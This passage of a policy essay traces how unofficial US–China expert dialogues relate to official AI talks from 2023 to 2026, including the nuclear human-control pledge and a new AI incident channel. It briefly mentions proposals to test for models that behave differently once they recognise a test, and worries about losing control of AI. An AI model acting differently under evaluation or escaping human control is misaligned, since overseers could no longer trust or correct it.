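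Technical experts can also reveal too much. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that a participant might pass on knowledge that helps a rival build more powerful systems, or might reveal how advanced their own country's systems are. The first can happen even in a conversation about safety, because a technique that makes a model easier to control can also make it more useful to a rival's armed forces. They recommend safer subjects, such as how companies manage risk and which red lines no developer should cross. But restricting the subjects would remove some of the advantage of inviting technical experts.

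People from AI companies have commercial interests, too. Singer accepts this but thinks governments can allow for it. The Chinese may be harder to convince. In September 2026, American AI companies called for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and NPR reports that the idea was poorly received in China. A country trying to catch up has an obvious reason to distrust such a proposal from the companies in the lead.

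### Scientists in the early nuclear talks

Scientists also started the first nuclear exchange between the two countries, and private foundations paid for the American side, so talks like IDAIS have a precedent. The AI scientists make a similar connection in their Beijing statement, where they recall that cooperation between scientists and governments "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War.

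Panofsky met people who had designed China's bombs and who reported every night to the technical head of the weapons programme. The Chinese members of IDAIS include leading researchers and company executives, but none is known to speak for a military AI programme. If the 1988 exchange influenced Chinese policy at all, it was probably because its Chinese members were so close to the weapons programme, not simply because they were scientists.

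The new participants also use nuclear ideas, although they did not attend the nuclear talks. Siddiqui and colleagues cite American–Soviet cooperation on nuclear safety as proof that rivals can work together. Guest and Williams suggest discussing an AI counterpart to the IAEA or to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which countries control exports of nuclear technology. Kimmel describes a proposal called Plan A, which borrows from arms control. Under the plan, countries would declare their computing power and pause the training of AI models by 2029.

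Such plans depend on openness and inspection, which China resisted in the nuclear talks. Kimmel warns that Beijing may see the plans as a covert way to contain its rise. A computer scientist who proposes inspecting data centres is therefore likely to face many of the objections that American nuclear experts heard when they asked about warheads.

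## What the official AI talks of 2023 to 2026 show

The two governments' actions on AI are a stricter test of the three views than experts' accounts of their own meetings. The official record begins on 15 November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and endorsed a government dialogue on AI.

### How AI reached the 2023 summit

An unnamed participant in the Thailand series told DefenseScoop that Track II talks had put AI on the summit's agenda. The timing gives this claim some support, since the Brookings dialogue had held its eighth round less than seven weeks before the summit. Brookings wrote the following spring that its teams had worked discreetly in part to help the two governments "gain confidence in dealing directly with each other".

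But the summit also came a year after ChatGPT's release, when many governments were taking up AI, so the subject might have reached the agenda anyway. The Chinese leaders also had their own interest in it. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious at Woodside about wanting an emergency line for AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper he believed they were convinced the two countries had to cooperate, though they felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

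Sullivan does not credit unofficial talks with the decision. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he calls them valuable but says there is "no substitute" for governments talking directly. Sullivan ran the official diplomacy, so he has reason to credit diplomats, and the Thailand participant likewise has reason to credit Track II. The unofficial talks probably made some officials more inclined to recommend a subject that their leaders were already willing to discuss.

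Even if the participant is right, the claim supports the case for unofficial AI talks more than the case for their continuity with the nuclear talks. Jack Shanahan, the only member of the Thailand series whom DefenseScoop names, had worked on military AI.

### Geneva, May 2024

The dialogue the presidents had endorsed met once, in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led an American team of technical experts, according to a July 2026 Brookings commentary by Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander. China sent political and foreign policy officials led by Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

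Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the meeting went wrong because the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. The officials saw these American limits on selling advanced chips to China as an attempt to hold their country back. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives much the same account. MacCarthy and Schonander, however, say the meeting focused on military uses of AI. It may have covered both subjects, but people who write about the talks disagree about their purpose.

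Ryan Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in the Brookings podcast of July 2026. He said the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and what they would achieve. Sullivan, who was one of the people responsible for the meeting, concedes that it produced no significant results but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

Geneva is awkward for the view that continuity helps. A few weeks earlier, Brookings had published its own suggestions for the official talks, drawing on almost five years of dialogue with CISS. It proposed that officials discuss four dangers:

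- military AI that escalates a conflict by accident
- AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, dams and power grids
- the use of AI to develop dangerous pathogens
- fake videos that interfere in politics

Export controls were not on the list, but they dominated the meeting. The American experts may well have known that Beijing would raise them. A Track II group can warn officials about what the other side wants to discuss, but it cannot make the other side drop the subject, and it cannot do the diplomats' preparation.

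The official talks give slightly more support to the view that impasses from the nuclear talks carry over into talks on AI. No account of the Geneva meeting mentions no-first-use, missile defence or the size of China's arsenal. But the Chinese officials treated a technical subject as part of the whole relationship, as Chinese nuclear experts had done with "strategic stability". Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Chinese delegates to the nuclear talks had been wary of official talks for similar reasons.

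Sullivan, though, was describing Chinese officials in general and capabilities of any kind. Those officials did not need to learn this suspicion from nuclear veterans. Many Americans are suspicious too, based on precedents from trade and cyber security rather than nuclear weapons. They fear that Beijing will say it is behind and use this to win concessions, as they believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization and when it negotiated with the Obama administration over cyber attacks. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts Chinese officials' claims that their country is not interested in AGI.

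The meeting also complicates the view that AI talks need different participants, because changing one delegation achieves little unless the other side changes its own. The Americans brought technical experts, who had no counterparts in the Chinese delegation.

### Where the human-control pledge came from

In Lima, Peru, in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan calls this their first substantive joint statement on the national security risks of AI. It is also the official result that the unofficial talks most plausibly influenced, because Brookings had reported by April that its experts and those of CISS agreed on the same principle.

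In the Brookings webinar of January 2025, Colin Kahl, the head of the American team, said that the dialogue had revealed a shared aim of keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that he was proud to say the presidents had endorsed it. He did not say that the presidents got the idea from the experts. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and said that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

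Forrest's version does not fit the dates. The teams published their main glossaries in August 2024, less than three months before the pledge. Sullivan writes that the governments negotiated for more than a year, and Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler likewise describe a year of "grinding diplomacy" in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). The negotiation must therefore have been under way by about November 2023, some nine months before the glossaries appeared. The teams also had no common glossary.

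Kahl's more careful version is harder to judge because nobody has said when the experts reached their agreement. It was not among the shared positions that John Allen published in 2020. They could have reached it at any time between then and April 2024, before or after the official negotiation began. If they reached it afterward, they may have been following the officials. The Chinese side kept its government informed, so ideas could pass between the officials and the experts in either direction.

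The experts proposed the idea before the presidents announced it, so they were not repeating the announcement, but this does not prove that the presidents adopted the idea from them. Both groups could have reached the same conclusion separately, since, as Sullivan remarks, it would be hard to find a reasonable person who wanted to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. Officials could also have taken the wording from multilateral bodies, where governments were already discussing similar language and Russia had opposed it.

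Sullivan gives two reasons why it took a year to negotiate a seemingly obvious principle. Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and a joint statement with Washington would reveal a difference between China and Russia. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither country's decision to keep humans in control depended on a promise from the other, and that the governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. These explanations are compatible, because two governments that already intended to keep humans in control could still have spent a year deciding whether to say so together.

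On either account, the experts had agreed on the easy part. They may have helped with the hard part by convincing people in Beijing that the American proposal was sincere. Shanahan may have meant something like this when he told NPR that Track II work helped prepare the pledge. Confirming it would require testimony from an official that an unofficial meeting had changed the government's advice. Sarah Beran gave roughly that kind of evidence about the military talks that resumed after the 2023 summit. Sullivan was well placed to give similar evidence about the pledge, but his account of the negotiation includes none.

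The pledge counts against a strong form of the impasse view. China had put off official nuclear talks in July 2024, and four months later Xi agreed to a statement about nuclear weapons because its subject was AI. Agreement was possible because the statement did not require China to disclose anything about its arsenal and did not address any of the old disputes, but this also kept the statement narrow.

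### What the presidents left out

The presidents did not define "human control" or set up a way to check whether either country keeps its word. Sullivan points out that inspectors cannot count algorithms the way they count warheads, and that it is even harder to discover everything an algorithm can do. The pledge is also hard to verify because it concerns what a leader and a few officers would do in the minutes before a nuclear launch, when no inspector would be watching.

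The promise also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much bigger commitment. Both countries remain free to use AI elsewhere in command and control, for instance to suggest targets or to interpret warnings, and a false alarm could still lead to a launch.

To fill some of these gaps, Stokes and Remler proposed that officials move the discussion of AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could decide what the pledge means in practice, and extend the talks to conventional weapons. They asked, for example, what should happen if an AI system launches a cyber attack on the wrong target, or if one country's drone ship collides with the other's. Veterans of the nuclear talks would be obvious people to invite to the discussion of nuclear operations.

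For 18 months the two governments held no such talks. Sullivan had called the pledge "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but he says they did not seem particularly interested. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, the Chinese side raised AI as a general area for cooperation. According to Stokes and Remler, the two sides did not discuss it in depth or follow up on it.

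Beijing had been the reluctant side in nuclear talks, but in 2025 Washington seems to have been the more reluctant side on AI. The Brookings dialogue met twice that year, but there is no sign that this made the administration more willing to hold official talks.

### The return to official talks in May 2026

The administration changed its mind after Anthropic said on 7 April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for the effort to restart official talks. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm about Mythos in both capitals led to the quiet discussions before Trump's visit to Beijing.

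The change was sudden. In the newspaper's report, published the week of the visit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. An American official told reporters that the visit was a chance to "open up a conversation", according to Semafor's *Trump trip to China to focus on Iran, AI, and trade*. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would draw up a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an official dialogue.

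Export controls, which had dominated the Geneva meeting, hardly came up at the Trump-Xi summit. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the two sides had not discussed chip controls. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to China's progress towards making its own chips, which left Beijing less eager for relief. If so, the dispute over controls became less of an obstacle because China's interests had changed, not because experts had found a way around it. That fits the argument that governments set the limits of these talks regardless of who attends.

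The Brookings dialogue does not clearly pass Santoro's test of helping official talks to start, because Mythos is enough to explain the restart. But in Dubai, six months before Bessent named the danger of non-state groups using AI, the dialogue's teams had played out a scenario about it. The dialogue's more modest contribution was that when officials suddenly needed people who had thought about this danger together with Chinese colleagues, some already had.

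Some former officials wanted the talks as a way to learn about the other side, a reason familiar from the nuclear dialogue series. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, told an audience in July that Washington can learn through dialogue where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded and failed. Chow (2026) reports her remarks in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* and notes that the governments had announced few details by then.

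MacCarthy and Schonander worried about a repeat of the Geneva talks. They mentioned a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, who would have brought authority but no technical knowledge. They recommended that each government pair senior officials with technical experts and keep export controls out of the talks.

### Finance officials take the lead

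The governments gave the AI talks to their economic officials. On 20 September 2026 Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer in New York for trade talks that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He and Bessent led the two sides, according to the ministry's Chinese-language statement, carried by the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

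Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On 26 September the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up separate work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS News saw no major breakthrough in the results.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements of the new forum, which are almost identical except for its name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". Many people use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than any human, so American and Chinese officials could easily misunderstand each other about what the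 dialogue covers.

The two sides' positions at the summit were also far from those they took in Geneva in 2024, when the Americans pressed for caution and the Chinese dismissed it. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted new curbs. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Xi's appeal, however, was general and committed him to little.

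Finance officials took charge for practical reasons. Bessent and He already had a working channel, and Bessent had become worried about AI after meeting the heads of large American banks, whose systems a model like Mythos might be able to break into. Before the May summit, the Daily Signal relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Bessent would lead the American side. The same report listed models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems and attacks by non-state groups as possible subjects.

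Nuclear veterans did not lead these talks, and nothing suggests that they chose the subjects. Much of their experience is also less useful in talks on AI. Sullivan points out that arms control has dealt chiefly with threats between states, whereas AI also brings threats from non-state groups and from systems that pursue the wrong aims. A government can try to deter another government but cannot count on deterring a terrorist who has downloaded a model. Nuclear security, the subject of the CACDA–NTI dialogue, is the most relevant part of the nuclear field because it deals with thieves and saboteurs.

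None of this rules out a smaller influence. The governments have not published full lists of their delegations, and a veteran could have advised either side. The incident channel also resembles the nuclear hotline, and ChinaTechNews called it "nuclear-hotline-style" in a headline. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit with projects on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and crisis communication, published a commentary on the plan. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking" in its title.

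The argument for a hotline is common to the nuclear and AI talks, but it could have reached the official AI talks without any person or organisation from the US–China nuclear series. Xi and Wang were already interested in an emergency line for AI in 2023, and almost any diplomat knows about the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

The official talks do not support the case for different participants either, because the leaders were neither computer scientists nor arms controllers. That case rests on the subjects to be discussed. At a Brookings event on 6 October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that technical experts compare ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI, and ways to test models that may behave differently once they recognise a test. Kyle Chan of Brookings wanted to begin with "selective sharing", including discussion of incidents that are already public.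 China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes both proposals.

At the same event, someone asked James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage. "The short answer is no," he said. Lewis thinks the two countries see the risks too differently and lack the data for such a negotiation, and he would start with standards and guidelines.

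### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent described his hopes for the next meeting in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also described the incident channel as a direct way for the two sides to warn each other about serious events.

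A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On the unofficial side, Qi Haotian of the Chinese Brookings team had already drafted the contents of such an alert in June. If the governments publish a similar format, it will be better evidence of the unofficial talks' influence than the human-control pledge, because two groups are much less likely to come up with the same list of specific items independently.

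Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington had tightened its chip export restrictions just before the meeting. Such restrictions had dominated the discussion in Geneva, but this time they did not prevent an agreement.

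The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said humans should always be involved in military decisions that use the technology. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). The Chinese government said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (quoted in Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

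The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the pledge that Biden and Xi made, but it is less firm:

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who announced it | The two presidents | Bessent, in a television interview |
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions that use AI, especially major actions |
| What humans must do | Keep control | Be involved |
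| Published wording | Yes | None |
| Means of checking | None | None announced |

An officer who is only notified of a strike could count as "involved" without having any control over it. Bessent also did not define a "major" action, so a government could argue that a single strike by an autonomous weapon is too small to count.

The unofficial talks again preceded the official ones. The Brookings teams had endorsed "appropriate" human control of AI weapons by 2020, and six years later, by Bessent's account, the presidents had reached a similar and equally vague position. The experts have since done more detailed work on what human control requires, but none of it appears in the governments' announcements.

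A finance minister announced a limit on military action. The leaders put nuclear risk itself into a separate dialogue, which Trump, Xi and Putin announced in Shenzhen. Nuclear veterans are more likely to find an official role there than in the AI dialogue, unless one of the governments decides to discuss AI in NC3 at the working level, as Stokes and Remler proposed.

The governments had promised another exchange on AI for November. It is not clear whether they held one separately or treated the leaders' meeting as the exchange. On 23 November, Brookings held an online discussion of the next steps for the dialogue and the incident channel. Five days later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.
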